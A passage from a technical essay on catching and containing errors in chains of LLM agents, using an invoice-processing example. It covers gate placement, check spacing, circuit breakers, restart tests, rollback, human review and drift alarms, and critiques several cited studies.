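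That later run was part of a second experiment, which compared no checking, one check after the last agent, and a gate at every handoff. All the checks used the same number-matching program. When a gate found a wrong figure, it added a note with the correct figure for the next agent to use.

| Result | No check | One check at the end | Gate at every handoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered figures left in the report | 60.7% | 58.4% | 16.2% |
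| Reports with no altered figures | 18.6% | 20.0% | 68.6% |
| Quality score, out of 5 | 4.16 | 4.44 | 3.93 |

The gates removed most of the errors, and only one of their 266 flags was a false alarm. The quality score fell mainly because in 87 of the 266 cases (33%) the next agent dropped the wrong figure without using the right one, which left a gap in the report. The score measures only whether a report is consistent, so a fluent report with a wrong figure can score higher than a correct one with a gap.

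### Why the comparison favours early gates

*The Hallucination Snowball* concludes that the timing of a check matters more than whether there is one. The experiment doesn't establish this, because the end check ran on a finished report and could detect errors but not correct them. The differences between the first two columns must therefore be chance variation between runs, including the 0.28-point difference in quality, which is more than half the size of the fall from 4.44 to 3.93. A fair test would let the end check replace a wrong figure or send the report back. The number matcher still found 67.1% of the errors after the last agent, so an end check that could do this might have removed many of them.

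The gates also had the correct figures to compare against, which is a best case because most gates don't have them. Every error entered at the first agent, which is when an early gate helps most. Natural faults often arise early too, but a gate after the researcher can't catch a mistake the writer makes later.

The study recommends prioritizing the first gate because it flagged 75.4% of the altered figures, while all three gates together flagged 76.9%. But the researchers never ran the first gate alone. Despite its warnings, 70.2% of the altered figures were still in the analyst's text. That share fell to 24.6% after the second gate and the writer. Agents often seem to have needed a second warning, so the first gate alone might have left many more errors in the report.

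The case against the third gate is also weaker than it looks, because the gate appears to have caught roughly 44% of the errors that reached it. The researchers report that it caught 10.7% of the errors and conclude that nearly 90% were beyond recovery by then. But the 10.7% appears to be a share of all 346 errors, which is 37 errors, and only about 85 remained in the writer's text.

The researchers also multiply the three gates' miss rates (0.246 × 0.483 × 0.893) to predict that 10.6% of errors would escape all three, but 23.1% did. The calculation assumes that the gates miss errors independently, but they were the same program with the same correct figures, and the second and third gates together caught only five errors that the first had missed. Adding copies of a gate can repeat a warning, but it does little to catch errors that the gate can't detect.

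The models were also old by late 2026. GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash ran the chains. As a judge, the newer Qwen3.5-397B caught 87.0% of the errors in the first agent's output, while GPT-4o caught 72.0%. Better models won't remove the problem, because a wrong but plausible amount doesn't look suspicious to a judge that can't see the filings. All the judges caught a larger share of altered percentages than of altered dollar amounts, probably because a large change to a percentage more often gives an absurd figure.

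### One late gate or three gates

Even if errors become harder to catch later in the chain, a late gate can still catch mistakes by every agent before it. Suppose a judge in the invoice chain catches 72.0% of mistakes at the next handoff, 60.4% one agent later and 53.2% two agents later, as GPT-4o did with the altered figures. The table counts each faulty job by its first mistake and assumes that a gate never catches a mistake that an earlier gate missed.

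| Position of the gate | Checks a day | Faulty jobs that reach the handoff | Faulty jobs caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| After intake | 1,000 | 50 | 36 |
| After pricing | 1,000 | 98 | 64 |
| After the invoice | 1,000 | 143 | 88 |
| All three | 3,000 | 143 | 103 |

A single gate after the invoice catches 85% as many faulty jobs as three gates, with a third of the checks and fewer chances for a false alarm. So even if the second premise is true, it doesn't by itself justify a gate at every handoff.

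The late gate needs evidence about all the earlier work, including the customer's original order. The financial chain lost this kind of evidence when it turned figures into prose. Passing the original figures in separate fields might prevent the loss, but the Snowball experiments didn't test that.

Catching an error late also wastes the work of the agents in between. In the invoice chain, that work costs a few cents, but if one of the agents spends hours running experiments, a gate in front of it may save more money than it costs even if it stops only a few doomed jobs.

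### Checking each step or only the result

Some evidence for step-by-step checking comes from diagnosing faults after a run, which is a different goal from stopping them during one. In *AgentEval*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) used a GPT-4o judge to find faulty steps in recorded runs of three business workflows. Human experts had marked 195 steps as failing. Judging only the final output found 41% of them, judging each step separately found 67%, and the full method, which also accounted for dependencies between steps, found 89%.

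The gap between 41% and 89% is a poor guide to how many bad results each method would stop. The end-to-end judge inspected only the last step, so it could detect an earlier failure only if the final output was visibly wrong. Several failing steps can belong to the same job, and 63% of the step failures across the study came from errors further upstream, so a final check could catch every bad job and still miss most of the failing steps.

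The comparison between the two step-by-step methods is more informative because both used the same judge and scoring instructions. Adding the dependencies raised the share of failing steps found by 22 percentage points and cut the false-alarm rate from 15% to 7%. With the dependencies, the method also identified a fault's true origin 72% of the time, compared with 38% without them. When a step scores badly, the method checks the steps that fed into it. If one of those also scored badly, it treats the fault as inherited. Otherwise, it marks the current step as the origin.

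Engineers in a four-month pilot took a median of 22 minutes to find a cause with the system, compared with 4.2 hours before. The 4.2-hour figure came from a survey and the 22-minute figure from system logs, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. A company can get this benefit by scoring the steps of finished jobs, without using every score to decide whether to stop work.

### Choosing which agents to check on a fixed budget

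If a company can run only a few checks, it can plant faults to find out which agents' mistakes do the most damage. In *Sherlock*, Ro, Qiu and colleagues (2025) did this in more than 100 workflows, with over 15,000 recorded runs. They altered an agent's instructions, removed some of the text it received, or replaced its output with a faulty one. Then they reran the later agents and measured how much the final accuracy fell.

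Faults in the last agent did the most damage, followed by faults in the first, and faults in between did the least. Later agents often corrected faults in the middle, but no agent came after the last one to correct its faults. A misunderstanding by the first agent could affect everything that followed. Agents that combined several inputs were also more vulnerable. Sherlock therefore checks the last agent, then the first, then the others, starting with those that combine the most inputs. With the same number of checks, this gave more accurate results than spacing the checks evenly or placing them at random.

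The ranking nearly reverses the advice in *The Hallucination Snowball*, but differences between the two experiments explain most of the conflict. Ro and colleagues planted faults throughout the workflow, and their checks could revise any output, including the last one. They also measured how much damage a fault does when it occurs, not how often each agent makes one. If the pricing agent fails ten times as often as the payment agent, checking the pricing agent may still be the higher priority.

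The rule helps less in a straight chain, where every middle agent has one input and so ranks equally. The main model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, was also small, and a stronger one might repair more faults. But a company can easily repeat the method by planting a wrong quantity, price or customer number in saved jobs and counting how many of these errors reach the customer.

Sherlock also reduces waiting by letting the next agents start while a check is still running. If the check substantially revises the output, the system discards their work and runs them again. This cut the average time to a fully checked result by 22% to 49% on three sets of tasks. Starting early is safe only for work the system can discard, so a payment agent should wait for the check to finish.

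### How many steps to leave between checks

Checking often costs more in checks, while checking rarely means repeating more work after a failure. Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, give a formula for the best balance. Suppose a chain has n steps, each with error probability ε, and a check costs c times as much as a step. The system checks after every k steps and, if it finds an error, repeats all the steps since the last successful check. The average total cost is

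T(k) = (n/k)(k + c)(1 − ε)⁻ᵏ

Checking a chain of n steps after every k steps divides it into n/k segments. Each attempt at a segment runs k steps and one check. If each step has probability ε of an error, an attempt succeeds with probability (1 − ε)ᵏ, so a segment needs (1 − ε)⁻ᵏ attempts on average. Suppose a check takes as much work as c steps. When errors are rare and c is not too large, the best spacing is about √(c/ε) steps, so quadrupling c doubles the distance between checks.

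In the invoice chain, the formula applies to the three agents before payment, whose work is easy to repeat. With ε = 5%, the average costs, measured in agent runs, are:

| Cost of a check | Check after every agent | One check before payment |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 of a run (a fixed rule) | 3.19 | 3.51 |
| 1 run (a judge model) | 6.32 | 4.67 |
| 1 run per agent checked | 6.32 | 7.00 |

This supports using cheap fixed rules at every handoff and one judge before payment. The last row matters if the judge has to reread all three agents' work and each review is billed separately. One late check then costs as much as three early ones, so there is no saving to offset the repeated work.

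Zhao and colleagues tested the formula with GPT-6 Astra on chains of 16 arithmetic steps, where the model got about 4.9% of steps wrong. They counted each check as equal to 1, 4 or 16 steps of work, and the spacing that required the least total work was 4, 8 or 16 steps respectively, as the formula had predicted. A program that knew the right answer did the checking, so the test covers only the work of repeating steps.

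The formula assumes that the check is never wrong and that each new attempt is independent. If the intake agent misreads an ambiguous email the same way every time, going back to the start won't help. Because the check can be wrong, some earlier checks are also worth keeping if they use different evidence. *Rethinking Optimal Verification Granularity for Compute-Efficient Test-Time Scaling* (2025) reports a similar balance within a single model's reasoning, where checking every step was often not the best use of computing power, but very infrequent checks hurt performance.

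The same logic can apply when people do the checking. The method in *When Should Users Check?* (2025) always includes a check at the end and works backwards to find the best earlier stopping points. It chooses them based on the time a person spends confirming the result, finding the first error and correcting it, and the time the agent needs to redo the remaining steps.

### Checking just before an irreversible action

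Repeating steps doesn't help once an agent has charged a customer or deleted a file. *Cordon* (2026) describes a trade-off between early checks, which can prevent damage, and later ones, which have more of the agent's behaviour to inspect but may come too late. The latest check that can still prevent the damage is one between the agent's decision and the action. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) argues for checking at this point because a wrongly refused action can usually go ahead later, whereas some wrong actions are permanent.

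In the invoice chain, this means checking the exact charge that the payment agent proposes before the payment system receives it. This gate can also catch the payment agent's own mistakes, which handoff gates cannot catch. With the same catch rates as before, and a rate of 50.9% for mistakes made three agents earlier, it would catch about 109 of the day's 185 faulty jobs, slightly more than the three handoff gates catch together.

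A gate's position doesn't help if the gate lacks the right evidence. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) ran 2,160 simulated customer-service conversations for an airline and a shop. Without gates, agents made a change they should have refused, such as cancelling a non-cancellable booking, in 11.1% of conversations. Im then had GPT-4.1-mini check each proposed change. In the strictest version, the agent could revise a rejected change twice before the gate blocked it.

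This gate didn't significantly reduce forbidden changes in any combination of agent and business. For the shop's GPT-4.1 agent, results got worse in 17 matched pairs of conversations and better in 4, but the difference wasn't significant after correcting for multiple tests.

Im traced two of the failures to the gate's input, a summary that kept only the first 800 characters of each message. In one case, the order's status began at character 950, so the gate couldn't confirm it, rejected a legitimate change five times, and ended the conversation. In the other, the summary left out the step where the customer had proved their identity. These two cases don't explain the overall result, but the gate would probably have done better if it had looked up the facts in the database.

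*Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) describes gates that check an agent's change to a record before the agent makes it. Each gate reads the database and applies a fixed rule to test whether company policy allows the change, for instance whether a booking is eligible for cancellation. On the same airline benchmark, these gates recovered a meaningful share of the silent failures, and the gain held up in a separate set of runs.

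*Declarative Skills for AI Agents in Knowledge-Grounded Tool-Use Workflows* (2026) tests an even simpler rule, which blocks every change until a required verification has succeeded. As expected, unverified changes fell from 4.3% to none of 467, because the rule makes them impossible. The agent completed 49.0% of tasks with the rule and 46.2% without it, so the rule did not measurably reduce task completion.

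Im also tried a rule that compared whether a task called for a change with whether the agent had made one. It caught all 11 forbidden changes human reviewers had confirmed in a sample, while the strongest judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, missed 6 of them. When given the policy document, that judge caught all 11 but also failed 40 of the 55 entirely correct conversations. The rule can't serve as a gate as it stands, because it ran after the conversations had ended and relied on the benchmark's answer key to determine whether each task called for a change. It also can't detect when the agent makes a required change with the wrong content.

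A check's result can go out of date even in the short time before the action. If a customer cancels an order after the gate has approved the charge, the charge is no longer valid. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and Yao, 2026) compares two ways to guard against this. A version check stops the charge if the record has changed at all, even if the customer has only updated a phone number. A check on the relevant facts, such as whether the order is still open and the total unchanged, lets the charge proceed after harmless updates. It has to run as part of the action itself so that nothing can change in between.

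### When corrections arrive late

Late checks could cause a different problem in systems where agents repeatedly revise their work. Suppose an agent calculates a quantity that is 10 too high, and a reviewer tells it to subtract 10. If the agent has already fixed the mistake before the message arrives, subtracting another 10 makes the quantity too low. The next correction may then push it too high again.

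Itkin (2026), in *Delayed Verification in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, models this kind of swing. In the simplest form of the model, the error x changes each round according to

xₜ₊₁ = axₜ − βxₜ₋δ

Here a is the share of the error that would remain after a round without the reviewer, β is the strength of the correction, and δ is how many rounds old the reviewer's information is. When a < 1, β > 0 and the delay is one round, errors die out if and only if β < 1 and a > −(1 + β). The second condition matters only if the agents overreact strongly to one another. When a is between 0 and 1, the only requirement is β < 1.

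For example, suppose the agents fix nothing themselves (a = 1), the error has been 10 for two rounds, and the delay is one round. With β = 0.25, the error falls to 7.5, 5 and 3.1, and keeps shrinking. With β = 1, it goes to 0, −10, −10, 0, 10 and 10, and repeats this cycle forever. With β = 1.2, the swings grow. Longer delays require weaker corrections. With a close to 1, the limit on β falls to about 0.62 for a delay of two rounds and 0.28 for five.

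A straight chain that handles each job once has no such loop, so the model doesn't apply to it. The model could matter if a reviewer keeps sending corrections to agents that have already moved on, provided the agents respond roughly as the equation assumes.

Itkin's experiments did not establish that delayed correction causes larger swings when agents check facts. In one experiment, a program calculated delayed corrections to numerical estimates and instructed the agents to follow them. Five of the six models showed clearly larger swings with the longer delay, but because the program imposed the correction rule, this shows only that agents can pass the effect along. The factual experiment compared immediate checking with a five-round delay on 400 questions. Its results were consistent with either larger or smaller swings, mostly because the agents often declined to answer, and those responses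 could not be scored as true or false.

If a system has such a loop, the reviewer can avoid this problem by sending the right value instead of an adjustment. An agent that receives "the quantity is 10" twice still ends up with 10.

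## When a circuit breaker stops the chain and how it restarts

A quality gate can reject every order for a day while the chain keeps running, leaving staff with hundreds of flags that have the same cause. A circuit breaker stops the flow of work after a run of rejections.

The term "circuit breaker" comes from house wiring. People used to plug so many appliances into one circuit that the wires overheated and sometimes set fire to the house, as Michael Nygard recounts in O'Reilly's extract from *Release It!*, his book on keeping business software running. In his technical note *Circuit Breaker* (2014), Martin Fowler credits the book with popularising the software version.

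A software breaker has three states. While it is closed, work flows through, as current does in a closed circuit, and the breaker counts failures. When the count reaches a limit, the breaker opens and refuses all work. After a waiting period, it becomes half-open and lets one trial call through. The breaker closes if the trial succeeds; otherwise, it reopens and the wait starts again. In one of Fowler's examples, the breaker opens after five timeouts in a row, and any success resets the count to zero. Microsoft's *Circuit Breaker Pattern* counts failures within a set period. Its waiting period gives the system time to fix the cause.

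In ordinary software, an open breaker keeps callers from waiting for a dead service and stops them from sending more requests to a struggling one. In an agent chain it also saves model fees. *Compound AI System Reliability* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) describes a retry loop that cost $2,400 over a weekend because a tool had returned malformed JSON and the retry rules didn't exclude that error. A breaker that counted format errors would have ended the loop after a few attempts.

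### What the breaker has to count

Some agent platforms use breakers much like the ones in ordinary networks. *Qualixar OS* (2026), for example, has one for each model provider, with a limit of 5 failures and a reset after 60 seconds. The breaker sits in the layer that calls the models, so it helps when a provider stops answering but can't detect a well-formed answer that is wrong. Paul and Nandy conclude that a breaker for AI systems must track quality measures as well as error codes.

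In the invoice chain, the breaker can count the gate's flags along with errors and timeouts, but it should not count flags raised when the agent worked correctly. If a customer orders a discontinued product, for example, a contract rule may rightly stop the order even though the intake agent made no mistake. Fowler also suggests separate limits for different errors, such as 10 for timeouts and 3 for failed connections. By the same logic, the company could trip the breaker after three prices of zero but allow many more low scores from a judge model.

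Limits based on time may need changing too. Paul and Nandy's breakers open after 5 failures in 30 seconds and stay open for 30 seconds. The invoice chain handles a job every 86 seconds on average. If orders arrive evenly, the chain can never have 5 failures in 30 seconds, and the 30-second wait would usually end before the next order arrived. Counting flags among a fixed number of outputs makes more sense.

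### How many flags should trip it

Suppose the gate at the first handoff has a catch rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. In normal running, with 5% of orders faulty, it flags 8.75% of outputs. The breaker looks at separate windows of 20 outputs, 50 windows a day, and trips if a window contains at least k flags. If each output has the same chance p of a flag and the flags are independent, the chance of a trip in one window is

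P(trip) = Σ C(20, j) pʲ(1 − p)²⁰⁻ʲ, summed from j = k to 20

where C(20, j) is the number of ways to choose j outputs from 20. Now suppose a model update makes the intake agent wrong on 40% of orders. The gate then flags 35% of outputs (0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.05). The table compares two limits.

| Limit | False trips in normal running | Windows that trip when 40% of orders are faulty | Average jobs before the trip |
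|---|---|---|---|
| 5 flags in 20 | 1.3 a day | 88% | 23 |
| 8 flags in 20 | One in about four months | 40% | 50 |

The lower limit stops the failing chain 27 jobs sooner on average. The gate still catches four in five faults during those jobs, so the higher limit lets only about two more faulty orders through. But the lower limit produces about 160 false trips in four months, while the higher limit produces about one. Unless faults are extremely expensive, the higher limit is the better choice here.

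Many breakers check the most recent outputs after every new one, which makes them more likely to trip by chance. A standard approximation for moving windows gives three or four false trips a day with a limit of 5, and about one every three weeks with a limit of 8.

A failure counter that resets after any success, as in Fowler's example, is a poor choice for partial failures. With 35% of outputs flagged, five flags in a row would take about 290 jobs on average, or seven hours. Such a counter works well only when nearly everything fails, as when the price list is offline and every price is zero.

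A breaker can also miss a total failure in a small part of the work. Suppose 5% of orders come through a new web form, and the intake agent gets all of them wrong. The overall flag rate rises only from 8.75% to 12.3%, and a breaker with a limit of 8 in 20 would take about 12 days to trip. A separate breaker for orders from that form would trip after about ten of them, or roughly five hours. But each separate breaker needs its own limit and adds false trips.

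### Failures that come in clusters

The calculations assume that each output is flagged independently of the others, but real failures often share a cause. At one company that Paul and Nandy describe, a scheduled job switched the embedding model, which turns text into numbers for searching, without updating the part that handled queries. The average similarity between queries and the documents they retrieved fell from 0.78 to 0.41. The system wrote fluent answers from irrelevant documents for nine days, until a user complained. In another case, a rebuilt search index made answers worse for eleven days.

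A breaker can catch faults like these more easily because the bad outputs arrive close together. In Paul and Nandy's own tests, a gate after the search step required an average similarity of at least 0.62. A similar gate would probably have rejected most searches on the first of the nine days, and a breaker could then have tripped almost immediately.

False alarms cluster too. Suppose a large customer sends 20 unusual but correct orders together once a week, and the gate flags 30% of them. Those 20 orders alone have a 23% chance of tripping a breaker set to trip at 8 flags, so they would cause a false trip about once a month instead of every four months. If the breaker trips at 5 flags, the chance is 76%. A company should therefore run the breaker over several weeks of saved flags, in their original order, before relying on a calculated rate.

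### What tests of breakers have found

The two long-running failures come from Paul and Nandy's study of 150 incidents, 97 from open-source projects and 53 from companies. In 51% of the incidents, the system kept passing its health checks while producing wrong outputs. These silent failures took an average of 4.2 days to detect, compared with 12 minutes for crashes. The invoice chain would process about 4,200 jobs in 4.2 days. The true delay may be longer, because the study left out silent failures that nobody noticed. It included only incidents with a documented cause that had affected users or alerted the staff on call.

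Paul and Nandy also planted faults in a system with six components, including a search step, a language model and a set of tools. They ran 23 kinds of fault 100 times each, with and without each safeguard. Circuit breakers cut the average spread of a fault from 3.8 components to 0.4. Quality gates caught 73% of silent declines before they reached users.

The fall from 3.8 to 0.4 shows that breakers can contain a fault, but not that users get a better result. An open breaker sends later components a fallback response, so the original fault is unlikely to reach them even if the fallback is useless. The study also doesn't report how often the safeguards stopped sound work, and it tested only one system, with old, small models. Its headline result, a 71% shorter recovery time with three or more safeguards, is relative to basic monitoring. Paul and Nandy acknowledge that many teams already use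 automatic retries, which would have been a stronger baseline.

Elina tested the breaker in Maat, the rule-based gate for agent chains, on two extreme cases. It never tripped on a healthy chain and always tripped on one with an agent designed to keep failing. In the failing chain, it cut costs by about 37%. The results show that the breaker works when an agent is clearly broken, but not how it handles a partial decline, such as faults rising from 5% to 40%, where the limit matters most.

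### When the breaker's memory causes the trouble

Maat's breaker also caused most of the false alarms in Elina's main trials. After repeated failures, the system checked later handoffs more strictly. The trials were supposed to be independent, but the breaker kept its state from one to the next, so some trials began with the strictest checks, which required every output to give the source of its information.

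The agents had often supplied this information beside individual facts, but the rule checked for it only at the top level of the output, so it rejected correct work. Old memory and this faulty rule together caused 22 of the 35 false alarms that Elina found. Either problem alone would have done less damage, because the faulty rule applied only at the strictest setting.

A breaker in an ordinary chain is meant to track failures across jobs, so the company should clear its record when old failures are no longer relevant to the current chain, such as after a repair or a change to the gate's rules, rather than after every job. The company should also keep test runs separate from live work. A breaker that makes the gate stricter needs particular care, because the stricter gate can raise more false alarms, which then count as further failures.

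O'Reilly's *Stability Patterns*, the opening of the chapter of Nygard's book that includes the circuit breaker, warns against assuming that more of these safeguards make a system better. In Maat, the breaker and the gate interacted in a way that testing either one alone could easily miss.

### Testing whether to resume

In ordinary software, a half-open breaker needs only a successful call to close again. An agent almost always returns something, even when its work is wrong, so the gate has to grade its trial output. One output is too little evidence, because an intake agent that is still wrong on 40% of orders has a 65% chance of passing the gate on a single trial.

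The table gives the chance that the chain restarts under four rules, with the same gate as before.

| Rule for restarting | If 40% of orders are still faulty | If the fault rate is back to 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 output passes the gate | 65% | 91% |
| 5 outputs all pass the gate | 12% | 63% |
| At most 3 of 20 outputs flagged by the gate | 4% | 91% |
| At most 3 of 20 saved orders wrong, against known answers | 2% | 98% |

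Requiring five perfect results prevents most bad restarts but also delays many good ones, because the gate flags some sound work. A larger trial that allows a few flags prevents more bad restarts and delays fewer good ones. Testing on saved orders with known answers is better still, because the gate's mistakes don't affect the result. The company can run these orders immediately, and it should keep the trial outputs away from the payment agent.

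The saved orders need to include the kind that caused the trip. If only orders from the new web form went wrong, 20 ordinary emails would all pass whether or not the repair worked.

Waiting also helps less with a faulty agent than with a network fault. An overloaded service may recover on its own within a minute, but an agent with a bad instruction will still have it after an hour. A timer makes sense when timeouts tripped the breaker, but after wrong outputs the breaker should normally stay open until somebody has found the cause. Fowler recommends that staff be able to trip and reset breakers themselves, which also lets them stop a chain when a customer reports a fault the gate can't detect.

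### Work that passed before the trip

Stopping the chain does not correct the orders that have already gone through. With the limit at 8 flags, the failing chain handles about 50 orders before the breaker trips. The gate accepts about 33 of them, and 4 of those are wrong, or one in eight, compared with about one in 90 in normal running. The accepted orders are therefore worth rechecking. At two minutes each, checking all 33 takes a little over an hour.

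The company can do this only if it records which orders passed and which version of the agent handled them. It could also hold every charge for two hours. In this example, the breaker would trip within two hours of the change about 87% of the time, early enough for the company to cancel the faulty charges. The delay would matter little for an invoice but would be unacceptable for something like an emergency alert.

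### Falling back to another way of working

The fourth premise of the argument for checking between agents is that stopping or repairing the work gives a better result than letting it continue. This depends largely on what the system does next. In *SHIELDA*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025) reviewed 55 studies of failures in agent systems and sorted the responses into three groups: handling the problem locally, changing the flow of work, and restoring an earlier state. They found little support for moving to another response when the first one failed.

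The simplest way to change the flow is to switch to another method or queue the work. Fowler's examples are saving a card authorisation for later and displaying slightly old data. In the invoice chain, the company could go back to the previous model, use a plain price lookup for standard orders, or leave the orders waiting. A two-hour stop delays about 83 orders, which may be acceptable if the alternative is billing many of them wrongly.

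*Agent Capsules* (Ray, 2026) describes a system with a working fallback based on quality. The system saves money by merging several agents into one model call, but merging can make the results shallow or leave agents without their tools. If the average of recent quality scores falls below a chosen floor, the system returns to separate calls. In the experiments, its choices matched those of a carefully hand-tuned system once it had collected enough scores. The fallback is strong because separate calls are the normal way to run the agents, so the company loses only the saving. By default, however, the system has no judge to supply the scores, so the fallback is off.

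When a tool breaks, switching to another can work just as well. *Graph-Based Self-Healing Tool Routing for Cost-Efficient LLM Agents* (Bholani, 2026) describes a program that finds the cheapest working route through a set of tools and takes another route when one fails. If one payment provider is down, for example, it uses a second. The program got all 19 test scenarios right with 9 model calls, while an agent that asked the model what to do at every step needed 123 to do the same. A fixed workflow failed silently in three scenarios, where failures combined in ways its programmer hadn't planned for.

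Bholani's system reacts to timeouts and error messages, so it wouldn't switch away from a tool that returned wrong prices. A fallback response can also create a silent failure if the next agent mistakes it for ordinary data. The assistant that turned an HTTP error page into news of a "platform crisis" made this kind of mistake. The response should carry a field that marks it as a fallback, and a fixed rule should decide which later agents may use it.

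### Retrying or asking a question

Retrying makes sense if the cause is temporary, but otherwise it may repeat the failure. In *OrchestraBench*, Chen, Gu and colleagues (2026) put five kinds of fault into a chain that did arithmetic with Claude Sonnet 4.6. When a tool failed, the agent always recovered by doing the calculation itself. It got the right result in 30% of runs when an instruction was ambiguous, and in none when the context was misleading, results conflicted or an action was taken too early.

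Retrying didn't repair those last three faults and only delayed their detection. This is partly due to the design, because the fault stayed in the agent's instructions on every attempt. But it can also happen in practice, for example if an intake agent has the wrong conversion from boxes to filters. Retrying until a gate accepts an answer also risks eventually letting a wrong one through.

Asking the upstream agent a specific question can improve the result. Lin, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested this with AgentAsk, a small model that reads each handoff and decides whether to ask a question, which agent to ask and what to say. It raised average accuracy by 3.3 to 3.5 percentage points in four multi-agent systems. Using GPT-5 to ask the questions raised accuracy by 4.4 to 4.7 points, but on one set of maths problems it added 34% to the cost, while the small model added about 5%.

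One question resolved 82.5% of handoffs with missing information, but only 49.5% of those where the agent lacked the ability to do the task. That pattern is plausible, since an agent can easily supply a unit it forgot to mention. The exact rates are less certain, because Lin and colleagues counted a problem as resolved if no further question seemed necessary, even though the answer could still be wrong.

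These questions came during normal work, before any breaker had tripped. After a trip, asking about every waiting order could produce hundreds of similar questions. It would make more sense to ask about a few, look for a shared cause, and then rerun the rest. If the evidence is wrong, the upstream agent may confirm its mistake.

### Going back to an earlier state

Rollback returns the chain to a point before the fault. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) defines it as restoring a saved state, then taking actions to compensate for anything the agents have already done outside the chain. It calls rollback the most demanding intervention for the surrounding software to support.

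*Revisable by Design* (2026) points out that a system can always remove the latest text from an agent's context, but can only partly reverse changes to the outside world. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) notes that correcting the text doesn't undo those changes. For example, deleting the record of a payment from the agent's context doesn't return the customer's money.

A restored agent may make the same payment twice. Payment systems often recognise a repeated request by a unique label, but Wang and colleagues explain that this protection can fail because a language model may word the request differently the second time. If the software builds the label from the request, the two labels won't match. Building it from the order number avoids this problem, provided the company allows only one charge per order.

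Restoring the agents can also bring back a faulty plan or instruction, so they often need better information when they restart. *Re-derivability Decides What a Staged Agent Pipeline Recovers After an Upstream Fault* (2026) suggests that the original task is a good first source. In its experiment, Bu, Peng and colleagues planted an error in the first stage of a four-stage chain that solved maths problems. In the normal setup, each later stage saw only the previous stage's output, and the chain got 20.8% of the problems right with Qwen3-14B.

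When the second stage also received the original problem, accuracy rose to 53.3%, and when all three later stages did, it reached 60.0%. The other three models improved too. Passing along the full history of the run was a poor substitute because the history included the error. Bu and colleagues tested small models and didn't restart any runs, but their results imply fairly clearly that after a breaker trips, each agent should get the customer's original order, and none of the failed attempt's conclusions unless somebody has checked them.

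### Actions that nobody can undo

There are established ways to reverse outside actions, but few systems have them. *POLAR* (2026) describes one system, SagaLLM, that prepares a compensating action for each step and runs those actions in reverse order after a failure. Another, STRATUS, keeps a list of its agents' actions so that a separate agent can undo them. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, found that rollback was the rarest capability it examined, and that undoing outside effects was rarer still.

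Many actions cannot be fully reversed. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) classified 536 tools that agents can use. Of the 203 that do more than read information, they labelled 115 (57%) irreversible. These are draft labels made with help from AI. When one author reviewed a sample, again with AI assistance, only about half the ratings matched the draft labels, and in most of the other cases the reviewer rated the action harder to undo. The 57% is therefore rough, but it doesn't seem to exaggerate the problem.

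By one definition, an action is fully reversible only if the system has recorded the earlier state, the agent has the authority to restore it, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. A wrong quantity in an internal record can meet all three conditions, but a wrong charge to a customer fails the third, because the customer may have noticed it or gone overdrawn before the refund arrives.

Restoring even a perfect backup can erase work done after the backup was made. In one of Waghmare and Sufi's tests, an agent edited a file and another person later changed a different paragraph. Restoring the saved copy removed the agent's edit but also the other person's change. A method that merged the two versions kept the later change when the edits were in separate paragraphs, and left the file for a person when the edits overlapped. In the invoice chain, restoring yesterday's copy of the order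 database would delete every order placed since, so the company should correct the affected records one by one instead.

### Sending the stopped work to people

As a last resort, blocked work goes to a person who can look at evidence the agents lack and call the customer if necessary. Elina notes that this review can also support the human oversight the EU's AI Act requires for high-risk systems, though it doesn't ensure compliance by itself.

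This works only if the person has time. Normally, the gate at the first handoff flags about 88 orders a day, which take nearly three hours to review at two minutes each. When 40% of orders are faulty, it flags 350, and the reviews take almost twelve hours. Romanchuk and Bondar (2026) argue in *The Responsibility Vacuum* that when decisions arrive faster than people can understand them, approval becomes a ritual in which the reviewer still signs but relies on whatever summary or green light is quickest to read. Adding automated checks can make this worse, because reviewers get more green lights but no more time. The argument is conceptual and has no data behind it, but the review times in the invoice chain give some reason to take it seriously.

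Asking for approval before every risky action can overload people too. When Waghmare and Sufi applied their rules to recorded runs of two agent benchmarks, the rules required an average of 1.6 approvals per harmless run. At that rate, and at two minutes per request, 1,000 jobs a day would need more than 50 hours of review.

A breaker can reduce this load, which is probably the best reason to put one behind a gate. Staff would otherwise review 350 flags a day that mostly share a cause. The breaker stops the chain after about 50 orders, so one person can investigate the cause and decide about the whole group. Romanchuk and Bondar similarly recommend making people responsible for batches or systems when they can't properly judge each decision.

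The benefit disappears if the breaker trips too often. With 1.3 false trips a day, staff would soon learn that pressing reset usually works, and might press it during a real failure. To decide properly whether to reset, they need to see a sample of the rejected outputs beside the customers' original orders, along with any recent changes to the model, instructions or gate. The restart test should still apply after they press reset.

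## Alarms for a change in the distribution of outputs

A circuit breaker reacts to a burst of flags, so it can take a long time to trip when an agent gets only slightly worse. Suppose a model update raises the intake agent's fault rate from 5% to 10%. With the same gate, the share of flagged outputs rises only from 8.75% to 12.5%, and a breaker set to trip at 8 flags in 20 would take about eleven days to trip. A distribution-shift alarm could detect the same change within a day, because it adds up small differences across hundreds of jobs.

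An alarm can also detect a change in the distribution of outputs, which is how often each value or kind of output occurs, even when the outputs pass the gate. When the pricing agent starts dropping the cents from its prices, whole-dollar prices go from 1% of outputs to all of them, although nearly every price is still within the gate's limits.

### Building an alarm in four steps

Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, sets out a general recipe for monitoring a language model in use. Applied to a handoff, it has four steps:

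1. Turn each output into one or more numbers.
2. Collect a baseline sample.
3. Keep a running measure of how much recent outputs differ from the baseline.
4. Fire the alarm when the measure passes a limit, chosen so that false alarms are rare while nothing has changed.

The first step can use the length of the output, a label such as "urgent", or the score a judge model already gave at the gate. It can also use a text embedding, a list of several hundred numbers that a model computes from a text so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. An embedding can reveal changes nobody thought to measure, but a small detail such as the missing cents may barely affect it.

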